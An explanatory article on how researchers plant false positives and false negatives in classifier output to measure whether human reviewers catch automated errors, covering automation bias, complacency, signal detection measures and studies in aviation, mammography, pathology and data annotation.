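# Synthetic classifier errors as a test of how people rely on automated judgments

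## Why researchers plant errors in a classifier's output

A classifier sorts cases into classes. Many of the classifiers that people work alongside have only two classes, and either flag a case as a possible problem or clear it. Examples include spam filters, programs that mark suspicious areas on X-rays, software that watches online exams for cheating, and the automated checks that platforms run on users' posts. Often a person reviews the classifier's output, looks at the case and makes the final decision. The quality of these decisions depends on what the reviewer does when the classifier is wrong. Researchers study this by deliberately showing reviewers wrong outputs. A wrong output that an experimenter creates or chooses to show is called a synthetic error or planted error, while one that the classifier produces by itself is a natural error.

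Most classifiers give each case a score that rises with the strength of the signs of trouble, then flag every case that scores above a threshold. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, and lowering it catches more real problems but also flags more harmless cases. The classifier's correct answers are true positives (harmful cases it flags) and true negatives (harmless cases it clears). Its errors are false positives (harmless cases it flags) and false negatives (harmful cases it clears). To count any of these, researchers need a reference answer that they treat as correct. It usually comes from other people, who can also be wrong.

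### A worked example

Suppose a platform runs 10,000 posts through a classifier, and 2% of them break the platform's rules, a share called the prevalence. The classifier flags 90% of the violating posts and 3% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives | 200 |
| Harmless | 294 false positives | 9,506 true negatives | 9,800 |
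| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right on 96.9% of the posts, but a program that cleared everything would be right on 98%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is more informative here. It is 180 out of 474, or 38%. Most of the flags are mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 3% of harmless posts, because harmless posts outnumber violating ones by 49 to 1. If 20% of posts were violating and both error rates stayed the same, precision would be 88%.

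Reviewers can correct errors only in the cases they see. In breast screening with computer-aided detection, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, the reader examines every image, marked or not. A large platform can rarely have people check every post, so it may send reviewers only the flagged ones. They can then clear some of the 294 harmless posts that were flagged, but they never see the 20 false negatives.

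Even a reviewer who does look at cleared posts will rarely see a false negative, because there is only one in every 476. Someone who checks 300 cleared posts will see 0.63 false negatives on average, and slightly more than half of such reviewers will see none. These errors are too rare to study by waiting for them to occur naturally. To observe 100 encounters with one, a researcher would need about 160 reviewers and nearly 48,000 judgments, almost all of them on posts the classifier got right.

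False positives are hard to study for a different reason. They make up 62% of the flags in the example, so reviewers see many of them, but researchers don't know which flags they are. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) describe this problem in *When Machines Mislead*, a study of Duolingo's remote English exam, which uses a model of typing rhythm to flag candidates who may be copying text from somewhere else. Proctors rejected 9% of the alerts the model itself produced in one period and 13% in a later one. Some of the rejected alerts may have been false positives that the proctors caught, and others may have been cheats whom they let through, but the researchers could not tell which were which. When researchers plant a false positive, they know in advance that the flag is wrong.

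### Three ways to get more errors

The most direct method is to falsify the output on a real case. Belzak and colleagues did this twice in 2025. For each round, they drew 170 exam sessions in which neither the model nor the proctors had flagged anything, attached a fake copy-typing alert to each, and mixed them into the proctors' ordinary work. The candidates already had certified scores, so no one's result was at stake, and the proctors did not know that any alerts were fake. The proctors rejected 50% of the fake alerts in the first round and 71% in the second, after Duolingo had rewritten its guidelines to require suspicious behaviour on the video.

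This design keeps much of the real situation, including real candidates, real recordings, and proctors who believe the decision counts, but the planted errors don't have the same cause as natural ones. A natural false positive occurs when something in an honest candidate's typing resembles copying, which at Duolingo's chosen threshold happens with about 1% of honest candidates. The researchers put the fake alerts on sessions that the model had scored very low, with averages of about −6.2 and −6.4 in log-odds, or a probability of roughly 0.2%. They also excluded every session that had gone to a second reviewer as a borderline case. The proctors were therefore reviewing unusually clean sessions, and they may have found the fake alerts easier to reject than the model's own mistakes. The researchers caution that fake signals may miss some of the complexity of genuine ones.

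Choosing the errors by hand can also distort them, since people have their own ideas of what a sensible mistake looks like. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, asked ten design students to act as an image classifier that recognises ingredients on a kitchen counter. The students watched a video of 12 ingredients and chose a right or wrong label and a confidence score for each, aiming for 50% accuracy on one run and 70% on the next. They mostly chose errors that a person might make, such as sugar for salt, and hardly ever an unrelated label such as carrot. They also projected their own ignorance onto the machine. Coconut oil, which some of them did not know, was given a wrong label 85% of the time, against 32% for the other ingredients. The students gave their wrong labels lower confidence than their right ones, whereas a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong. A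 reviewer who practised on output like theirs could learn to treat low confidence as the sign of a mistake, and so be badly prepared for confident mistakes. The sample was small, though all ten students had worked with machine learning before.

An experimenter can also fabricate the case itself, for example by writing a post that breaks a rule, programming a malfunction into a flight simulator or, in airport screening, using software to superimpose a fictional threat item on the X-ray of a real bag. The right answer is then as certain as possible, and a rare or dangerous event can appear as often as the study requires. However, fabricated cases may not resemble real ones. A researcher's violating posts, for instance, may be cruder or more cunning than those users write. If the researcher also writes the verdict, reviewers are working with a sham classifier, meaning output that the experimenter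 has written or simulated and presents as a working system's. How a working system would have handled the case remains unknown. Researchers can partly solve these problems by running the real classifier on the invented posts and keeping those it wrongly clears, so that the mistakes are the classifier's own even though the posts are not real.

Experimenters can instead collect natural errors and show them more often than they normally occur. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 film readers the software's output with 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which contained cancer. They selected the sets so that the output was incorrect for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same images without the software. On average, the readers with the software detected a smaller share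 of the cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers that the software had failed to mark.

In this design, the tool really made these mistakes on these real images, but their frequency is artificial. No screening clinic sees cancer in half its patients. Readers who notice the tool failing on so many cancers may trust it less than they would at work, and the study would then understate how much they normally follow it. Collecting real errors also takes a lot of work. In the platform example, finding all 20 false negatives means establishing a reference answer for 9,526 cleared posts. Real audits can yield only a modest number of errors. When human labellers checked the automated judge of chatbot safety failures behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), they disagreed with it on 84 responses, 10 of them apparent false positives and 74 apparent false negatives.

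### From radar operators to radiologists

The practice of planting artificial signals for people to detect is older than classifiers. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Vigilance* (2011), the disappointing performance of radar operators in the Second World War gave a major push to research on vigilance, the state of alertness needed to detect infrequent and unpredictable signals over a long watch. Industrial inspection was the other main task of this kind. In both tasks, an operator who watches carefully and sees nothing produces the same record as one who has stopped watching. In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with the real ones shown to radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The main hope then was to improve their performance, with measurement as a by-product.

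Once machines took over monitoring tasks, experimenters could plant failures in the monitoring itself. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated routine detected some system malfunctions and missed others. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or low level, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very well in both conditions. The researchers called the effect complacency, which in this field means checking less than the task requires because one expects the system to be right.

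Later in the decade, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised cockpits in simulated flights that contained deliberate opportunities for error. They were investigating automation bias, which is giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants because it is automated. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. An omission error begins with a false negative, while a commission error can begin with a false positive or with a justified warning that recommends the wrong action.

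Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work from the same years, shows most clearly what researchers can learn by planting errors. Eighty students each handled 100 events in a simulated cockpit, and half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions; 23% followed all six, and only one person followed none.

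Over all 100 events, though, the aided students did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. Measuring only overall performance would have made the aid look beneficial and hidden the harm. Skitka knew exactly where the aid would fail, and so could detect the harm by comparing the aided students' performance at those moments with an unaided baseline, the performance of people on the same cases without the aid. The errors were also easy to catch, because students could check each instruction against an infallible gauge, which few reviewers of a real classifier have.

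Medical researchers took up these ideas as computer-aided detection spread. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, drew on the cockpit studies to interpret their mammography research. Earlier evaluations had found that the software helped on average or made no difference. Their analysis showed that it reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for other readers on other cases, which an average conceals. They also found that the software could mislead readers who said they mistrusted it, so complacency could not be the whole explanation.

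In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI system's estimate beside them. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone replaced the correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. This figure isn't directly comparable with the nearly four wrong instructions in six that the students in Skitka's study obeyed. Skitka counted every wrong instruction that a student followed, while Rosbach and colleagues counted only the cases in which advice overturned a correct judgment.

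A platform can use results on planted errors to forecast how well its reviewers will correct the classifier's own errors, but only if reviewers treat both kinds alike. Suppose reviewers correct 70% of the false positives that an experimenter plants. If they corrected the 294 natural false positives in the example at the same rate, about 88 harmless posts would still be wrongly flagged after review. The actual number might be higher if, for instance, the planted posts were more obviously harmless than the ones the classifier flagged by mistake.

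## What false positives and false negatives each measure

A platform whose reviewers correct 70% of planted false positives still doesn't know how they treat false negatives. Judging a post the classifier flagged is a different task from finding a problem in a post it passed, and the same person can be good at one and bad at the other.

### Compliance and reliance on an all-clear

Compliance means acting on a flag, and reliance on an all-clear means taking no action because the classifier raised no flag. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) take this distinction from a 2001 paper by Meyer on how operators respond to automated signals. Many papers shorten "reliance on an all-clear" to "reliance", which is confusing because other papers use that word for any dependence on a machine.

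Complying with a flag and relying on an all-clear are both sensible when the classifier is right. A planted false positive tests for commission errors, in which reviewers comply with a flag they should reject. A planted false negative tests for omission errors, in which they rely on an all-clear they should overrule.

The match is less exact when the classifier labels every case. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, the aid gave no alert for the events it missed. A tool that prints "negative" above a diseased tissue sample gives an explicit false result, so a person who accepts it both fails to act and follows wrong advice. Results from one kind of aid may not apply to the other.

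Neither kind of planted error shows whether reviewers neglect correct advice. A reviewer who distrusts the classifier enough to overrule it every time will get a perfect score on the planted errors but will reject all of its correct answers. To detect this, researchers also have to record how reviewers respond to correct outputs.

### Acceptance rates and the unaided baseline

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers go along with. It equals 100% minus the catch rate. On its own it exaggerates the classifier's influence, because people also make mistakes without any help. A reviewer who flags a harmless post after seeing a false positive might have flagged it anyway. Researchers can allow for this by subtracting the unaided baseline:

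- Effect of false positives = share of wrongly flagged cases that aided reviewers flag − share of the same cases that unaided reviewers flag.
- Effect of false negatives = share of wrongly cleared cases that aided reviewers clear − share of the same cases that unaided reviewers clear.
- Effect of correct outputs = share of correct outputs that aided reviewers reject − share of the same cases that unaided reviewers get wrong.

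Suppose unaided reviewers misjudge 20% of harmful posts and 20% of harmless ones, and that with the classifier they behave as follows.

| Output shown | Reviewer's mistake | Aided | Unaided | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Accepts the flag | 35% | 20% | +15 |
| False negative | Accepts the all-clear | 35% | 20% | +15 |
| True positive | Rejects the flag | 10% | 20% | −10 |
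| True negative | Rejects the all-clear | 10% | 20% | −10 |

Wrong outputs lower these reviewers' accuracy by 15 percentage points, and correct outputs raise it by 10, so they will do better with the classifier than without it if it is right on more than 60% of cases. A reviewer who ignored the classifier would have a difference of zero in every row, while one who always followed its output would have +80 in the top two rows and −20 in the bottom two.

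### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can accept more false positives for two reasons. They may have become worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, or they may simply have become readier to call a post harmful. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made under uncertainty, separates the two. It uses the hit rate H, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate F, the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags:

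- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the reviewer distinguishes the two classes better, and a d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. The reviewer leans towards flagging when c is negative and towards clearing when c is positive.

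The reviewers in the example give these values:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Classifier flagged the case | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 |
| Classifier cleared the case | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | +0.45 |

Their sensitivity has hardly changed. They still tell harmful posts from harmless ones about as well as before, but they need less evidence to flag a post that the classifier has flagged and more evidence to flag one that it has cleared. This can be reasonable, since a flagged post is more likely to be harmful. If they had accepted 60% of the false positives while their hit rate stayed at 90%, d′ for flagged posts would have fallen to 1.03. That would be more worrying, and one possible cause is that they had stopped looking closely at flagged posts.

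Researchers cannot calculate either value from planted errors alone. For flagged posts, they can calculate F from the false positives, but they need true positives to calculate H. If a session has only four false positives and a reviewer catches them all, F is zero and d′ becomes infinite, so researchers have to pool reviewers or apply a correction.

### Counting only the answers that people change

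A stricter measure counts a case only if the reviewer was right at first and then switched to the classifier's wrong answer. This excludes mistakes the reviewer would have made anyway. Researchers can ask for an answer, show the classifier's output and let people revise, or they can have people judge the same cases in two separate sessions.

The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues used two sessions and produced 560 readings with the AI system's help. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the reference answer, because one kind of DNA test requires at least that share. In 67 readings, the experts changed their estimates to the AI's side of 25%. Of these changes, 38 made a correct estimate wrong and 29 made a wrong estimate correct. By this count the advice did slightly more harm than good, although the estimates improved on average.

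The 7% rate the researchers reported is 38 out of 560 readings. But an expert could make this error only when they had been right and the AI was wrong, and many of the 560 readings did not meet both conditions. If 140 had, for instance, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 27% of them. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Someone who puts a sample at 27% one day could easily put it at 23% two weeks later, and the experts never repeated the task without help to show how often this happens. Because the wrong advice came from a working model, the researchers also could not control the number or size of its errors.

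The number of switches doesn't measure how far off the new answers are. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown on half of the readings. The experts switched to a wrong answer in 19 of 280 readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the other design to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right. They analysed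 the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials (143 of 1,592), and the cadets in 3.9% (20 of 516).

These denominators also include trials in which the advice was correct. In a further analysis restricted to wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These rates still include people whose first answer was wrong, and who therefore had no correct answer to abandon. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, compared with 77% for the cadets. If both groups were about as accurate in the main task as in practice, the public gave up roughly 35% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about 11%. The gap between the groups would then be wider than in the published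 figures. Its cause is unclear, since the cadets differed from the public in nationality and training, and took the survey three years later.

The study measured only commission errors. Participants who received no recommendation also had no chance to revise, so the researchers could not see whether the lack of one would have misled them. The 9.0% and 3.9% figures also combine friendly aircraft labelled hostile with hostile aircraft labelled friendly, which a study of flags and all-clears would count separately.

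Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and they call this algorithm aversion. The figure is probably far too high. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject it roughly nine times out of ten. The researchers defined following advice as switching to it, so they appear to have counted people who already agreed with the AI as rejecting its advice.

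Asking participants for a first answer also changes the task. They examine the case and commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas many reviewers at work see the classifier's verdict first. Those reviewers may be easier to mislead than a switching study suggests, because they have no answer of their own to defend.

### Which error is harder to catch

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of error in five online experiments for Sandia National Laboratories. Each participant looked at 120 cloudy images of ten letter-like shapes and decided whether any of them was a perfect T, with its crossbar exactly centred. In the first experiment, 37 people worked without help and found about 74% of the Ts. In the others, a blue box marked the shape that a fake machine learning model had supposedly identified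 as a T.

The second experiment had 208 participants, and the sham model was right on between 50% and 95% of the images. When the model put a box around the wrong shape in an image without a T, participants usually noticed, though less often when the model was right 95% of the time. When the model left a T unmarked, they found it less than 70% of the time, which was less often than people with no model did. These participants came from a pool of workers with better records than those in the first experiment, so lower ability is unlikely to explain the result.

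In this task, people can verify a box by looking at one shape, but they have to search all ten to verify that no box was needed. The false negatives may have been harder to catch because they took more work to check, not because people trust an all-clear more than a flag. Many real classifiers create the same imbalance. A program that highlights a suspicious spot on an X-ray shows the reader where to look, but when it highlights nothing, the reader has to examine the whole image.

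Some images contained a T but had the box around a different shape. A participant who accepted the box without looking would have correctly answered "present". But people did badly on these images in the second experiment, which suggests that many checked the box, saw that it was wrong and stopped searching. To measure blind acceptance, an experimenter has to plant errors that lead anyone who blindly accepts the box to the wrong answer.

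In the third experiment, with 587 participants, Matzen and colleagues varied the mix of errors. Even when every error in a session was an unmarked T, people caught fewer of them than other groups did when every error was a false alarm. The last two experiments, with about 300 participants each, tested whether instructions could help. Telling people that certain images mattered most had little effect on how well they caught false alarms. But people told to take the most care over images without a T found more of the Ts the model had missed, perhaps because they paid more attention to images without a box. Warning people about a particular kind of model error made very little difference.

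Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, studied a task in which false positives and false negatives were about equally easy to check. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more numerous. A supposed AI labelled each of 60 samples "positive" or "negative", and was wrong on the ten samples with one particular 60:40 mix of colours. These errors were all false positives for some participants and all false negatives for others.

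In the first experiment, with 175 students, people followed false positives more often than false negatives (p = 0.003). But the direction of the error depended on which colour indicated disease, so the colours might have caused the difference. The second experiment, with 198 people, swapped the colours and found no significant effect of error type (p = 0.269). Among participants not warned about AI errors, the error rate on the misleading samples was 35% for false positives and 24% for false negatives. Among those who were warned, the rates were 15% and 19%. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. A third experiment, with 243 people, again found no significant effect of error type. In that experiment, people without AI help made fewer errors than those with it.

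The deepfake experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how a comparison of this kind can be hard to interpret without an unaided baseline. They recruited 400 people and analysed the answers of 390. Each participant judged two sets of 32 faces with labels from two fictional detectors, and half of the labels of each kind were wrong. Depending on the condition, participants agreed with 67–74% of the "real" labels but only 53–63% of the "synthetic" ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people relied on all-clears more than they complied with warnings.

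Participants who ignored the labels and called 60% of all faces real would still have agreed with 60% of the "real" labels and 40% of the "synthetic" ones. Because the two labels were equally common, the gap between the agreement rates equals the share of faces called real minus the share called synthetic. The published rates imply that participants called about 54–61% of the faces real, and they might have done so without any detector. The labels did have some influence, since participants called a face real 26 to 35 percentage points more often when it was labelled real. The data cannot show whether "real" labels had more influence than "synthetic" ones.

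### Whether false alarms do more damage than misses

Errors also affect how people treat the classifier afterwards. People learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. One simple theory is that false alarms reduce compliance (acting on an alarm), misses reduce reliance (trusting an all-clear), and neither affects the other behaviour. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley examined this theory, and whether false alarms were worse than misses, in a 2007 paper, *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*.

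Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants performed a tracking task while using an automated aid to monitor a system. Participants did worse with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses. The frequent false alarms slowed them down because they had to check every alert, and they also made more mistakes when the alerts were correct. When the aid tended to miss problems, they relied on it less and watched the raw data themselves.

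Later researchers have disagreed about whether the two behaviours are separable. Matzen and colleagues cite work by Rice and by Rice and McCarley in which each kind of error reduced both compliance and reliance on an all-clear, though false alarms reduced compliance more. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Chancey and colleagues in which the false alarm rate affected only compliance and the miss rate affected only reliance on an all-clear, which supports the simple theory.

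Zhou and colleagues' own results do not fit the simple theory. They told participants that one detector wrongly labelled 3% of real faces as synthetic and the other 30%. Among participants who had not read about the dangers of deepfakes, the higher stated rate reduced agreement with "synthetic" labels from 59% to 53%, as expected, but it also raised agreement with "real" labels from 67% to 74%. This response is reasonable if people assume that a detector with many false alarms has a low threshold for labelling a face synthetic and therefore misses few synthetic faces.

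By contrast, participants who had read about the dangers agreed with "synthetic" labels more often when the stated false alarm rate was higher (63% against 57%), while their agreement with "real" labels hardly changed. This is hard to interpret because the reading had not increased their reported concern about deepfakes. Participants also never experienced the stated rates, since both detectors wrongly labelled half of the real faces. The study therefore tested how people respond to a description of a classifier's errors, which may differ from how they respond after encountering the errors.

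The results from Sandia and from Dixon and colleagues are compatible. A single miss can be harder to catch than a single false alarm, while a long run of false alarms does more harm to people's use of the system than a long run of misses. This is because people who catch a false alarm learn that the classifier is unreliable, while a miss they overlook gives them no reason to change their behaviour.

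Whether the two behaviours are separable affects how experiments should be designed. If false alarms also change how people treat all-clears, the rate at which participants accept false negatives will depend partly on how many false positives they have already seen. Researchers can avoid this by giving different groups different kinds of error, as Matzen and colleagues did in part of their third experiment.

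### What a study of wrong outputs would miss

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists real predictions from an AI model that reads chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition with and without seeing the model's estimate. The reference answer came from five experienced chest specialists. The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Their estimates moved towards the model's but became no more accurate on average.

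Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines the two sources of information correctly. In their best-fitting model, leaving aside a constant term, a radiologist's final judgment follows this formula:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.87 × log(own odds)

Each number would be 1 for a person who weighted both sources correctly. The radiologists gave their own reading nearly the correct weight and the AI's prediction about a quarter of it. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI automation neglect.

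Neglect alone would only have made the AI less useful. The AI could make the radiologists' judgments worse because they also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. Both came largely from the same X-ray, so the radiologists counted some of the evidence twice. The predictions helped when the model ruled out a condition with high confidence, but did harm when its confidence was low.

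Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction is 16 times as likely for a patient who has the condition as for one who doesn't, and this time its evidence is independent. The correct odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist reaches only 38%.

If an experimenter had planted that prediction in a healthy patient's case, a radiologist who diagnoses the condition only above 50% probability would have rejected it and appeared vigilant. A colleague who combined the evidence perfectly would have reached 80%, accepted the false positive and appeared to suffer from automation bias. But when the patient is ill and the prediction is genuine, the colleague diagnoses the condition correctly and the first radiologist misses it.

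## Complacency, diligence and honest misjudgment

Suppose the platform's classifier clears a post offering two concert tickets, a reviewer agrees, and the seller turns out to be a fraud. The reviewer could have opened the seller's profile with one click. At least four things might have happened:

- The reviewer never opened the profile.
- The reviewer opened it but overlooked that the account was a day old and was selling the same two seats to buyers in six cities.
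- The reviewer noticed this but assumed that the classifier knew better.
- The profile looked ordinary, and nothing on the platform would have exposed the fraud. The reference answer came from buyers who complained weeks later.

A reviewer who skipped the profile because they expected the classifier to be right may have been complacent. One who saw the warning signs and still deferred checked diligently but gave the classifier too much weight. One who read the profile and found nothing unusual made an honest misjudgment, and would probably have made it without a classifier. A reviewer who opened the profile but overlooked a warning sign is harder to classify, because people also miss signs when they work alone, but an all-clear from the classifier may make this more likely.

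A mistake lowers the catch rate by the same amount whether the person didn't look, didn't notice the fraud, deferred to the classifier or was shown a fraud that couldn't be detected. Suppose two teams each accept 40 of 100 planted false negatives, giving both a catch rate of 60%. Most of the first team's mistakes came from people who never opened the profile, while the second team opened every profile but most of the frauds it accepted were undetectable. An instruction to open the profile would help only the first team. An unaided baseline would identify the undetectable frauds, because people without the classifier would miss them too, but it would not show which of the other three causes led to the remaining mistakes.

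Few studies record enough to tell complacency from honest misjudgment. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI advice or AI-generated content. They distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, successfully or not) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When fewer people accept wrong answers, researchers often infer that people checked more carefully.

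### Hiding the evidence behind a click

To find out whether people check the evidence, researchers can hide it until people ask for it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid named the cause, and the student confirmed or vetoed its diagnosis. The readings needed to check the diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers recorded what share of the necessary readings each student opened and how long the student took to decide.

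After five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. The simulation stopped as soon as the student responded, and the researchers asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings were related. Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. The fifth may have recognised the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

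The students probably did not make these mistakes through lack of skill. They had practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours on the first day, and only those who passed a test on the second day took part in the experiment. But eleven people are too few to show how common each explanation is. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier experiments with similar simulations, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not checked it fully.

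Half of the 88 students saw the aid fail once at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Among students who worked through all four half-hour blocks, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings when the aid was correct, compared with 92.0% for the others. The time they took did not differ significantly, so timing alone would not have revealed this difference in checking.

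Such lessons may not carry over from one part of the job to another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of the 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the others that failures could happen. Those who had experienced misses became less complacent about the alarm and made fewer omission errors. But they were no more careful with the aid's diagnoses, and followed wrong ones as often as the others did. Measuring how people check all-clears therefore doesn't show how diligently they check flags.

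Click records show only that someone opened a page, not that they read it, as with the four students who looked without taking anything in. The researcher also has to decide in advance which pages a careful person needs, but an experienced fraud reviewer might recognise the ticket seller from the wording of the post and never need the profile.

### Making disagreement more work

Another test of diligence is whether people will still correct the machine when doing so takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in pre-annotation, where an AI system suggests labels and people correct them. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through the crowdwork site Prolific. Each person saw ten tables from company reports. A greenhouse gas figure for a particular year and category of emissions appeared above each table with the words "according to the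 AI", and the person marked it correct or incorrect.

Beck and colleagues had prepared the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. Some wrong figures contained a spelling error such as a confused digit, some came from the wrong year or emissions category, and some broke the annotation rules. They also randomised three features of the task. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. Each participant's first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half could earn a bonus by being among the most accurate 10%. All participants were scored on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

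People who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures incorrect. They accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% vs. 66%, p = 0.028). The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes and time spent, but the difference in corrections remained.

Beck and colleagues conclude that the extra work reduced engagement. That may be true of some participants, but others may have looked harder, because someone who has to find the right value may discover while searching the table that the AI's figure was correct. The requirement shifted people's criterion, making them more willing to accept figures, but it did not clearly make them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. A drop in corrections is therefore weak evidence of laziness unless researchers also know how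 many correct outputs people stopped rejecting.

The kinds of error people missed are more informative. People caught 82% of the spelling errors and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the figures that broke the rules. Someone who accepts figures without looking at the table will miss all three kinds equally often. Since people missed only 18% of the spelling errors, blind acceptance can account for roughly 18 of the 69 percentage points of missed rule violations. Many of the other misses probably came from people who looked at the table but did not understand the rules, though some people may have looked only long enough to see that the figure was there.

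One table, from a BlackBerry report, gives clearer evidence of misunderstanding. The suggested figure was correct, but to recognise this, participants had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% answered correctly. Anyone who accepted the figure without checking it would have been right, so the other 79% were not blindly following the AI. But no group worked without suggestions, so the researchers could not measure how many of the mistakes people would have made alone.

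A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did, and suggest that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may be poor judges of its output.

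The high error rate probably helped the sceptics. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted everything. Suspicion therefore improved scores even if it led to no extra checking. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could easily lower accuracy. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of the difference.

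Three wrong figures at the start of the annotation task had no meaningful effect on how people treated later figures, whereas a single early failure made the students in the spacecraft simulation more careful. This may be because the failure was more obvious. In the simulation, a red alarm stayed on after a wrong repair, while participants in the annotation task had to notice the early errors themselves.

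### Speed and confidence

Software can easily record time per case, but the results are hard to interpret because a long time can indicate care, confusion or a break from the task. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. They also averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. Across participants, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. In the regression, however, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer wrong figures, but they also rejected more correct ones.

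A fast answer may reflect expertise rather than carelessness. *Radiologists 'get the gist' of cancer in breast images*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes research by Karla Evans and colleagues on specialists' rapid first impressions. Specialists could detect signs of abnormality in mammograms taken years before a lesion became visible, an ability that may come from reading large numbers of cases. A specialist who clears an image in a few seconds may therefore have examined it better than a trainee who spends a minute on it. Comparing each person's times on the same cases with and without the classifier controls for these differences in expertise, but a reader who gets faster with the classifier may have become more efficient rather than less careful.

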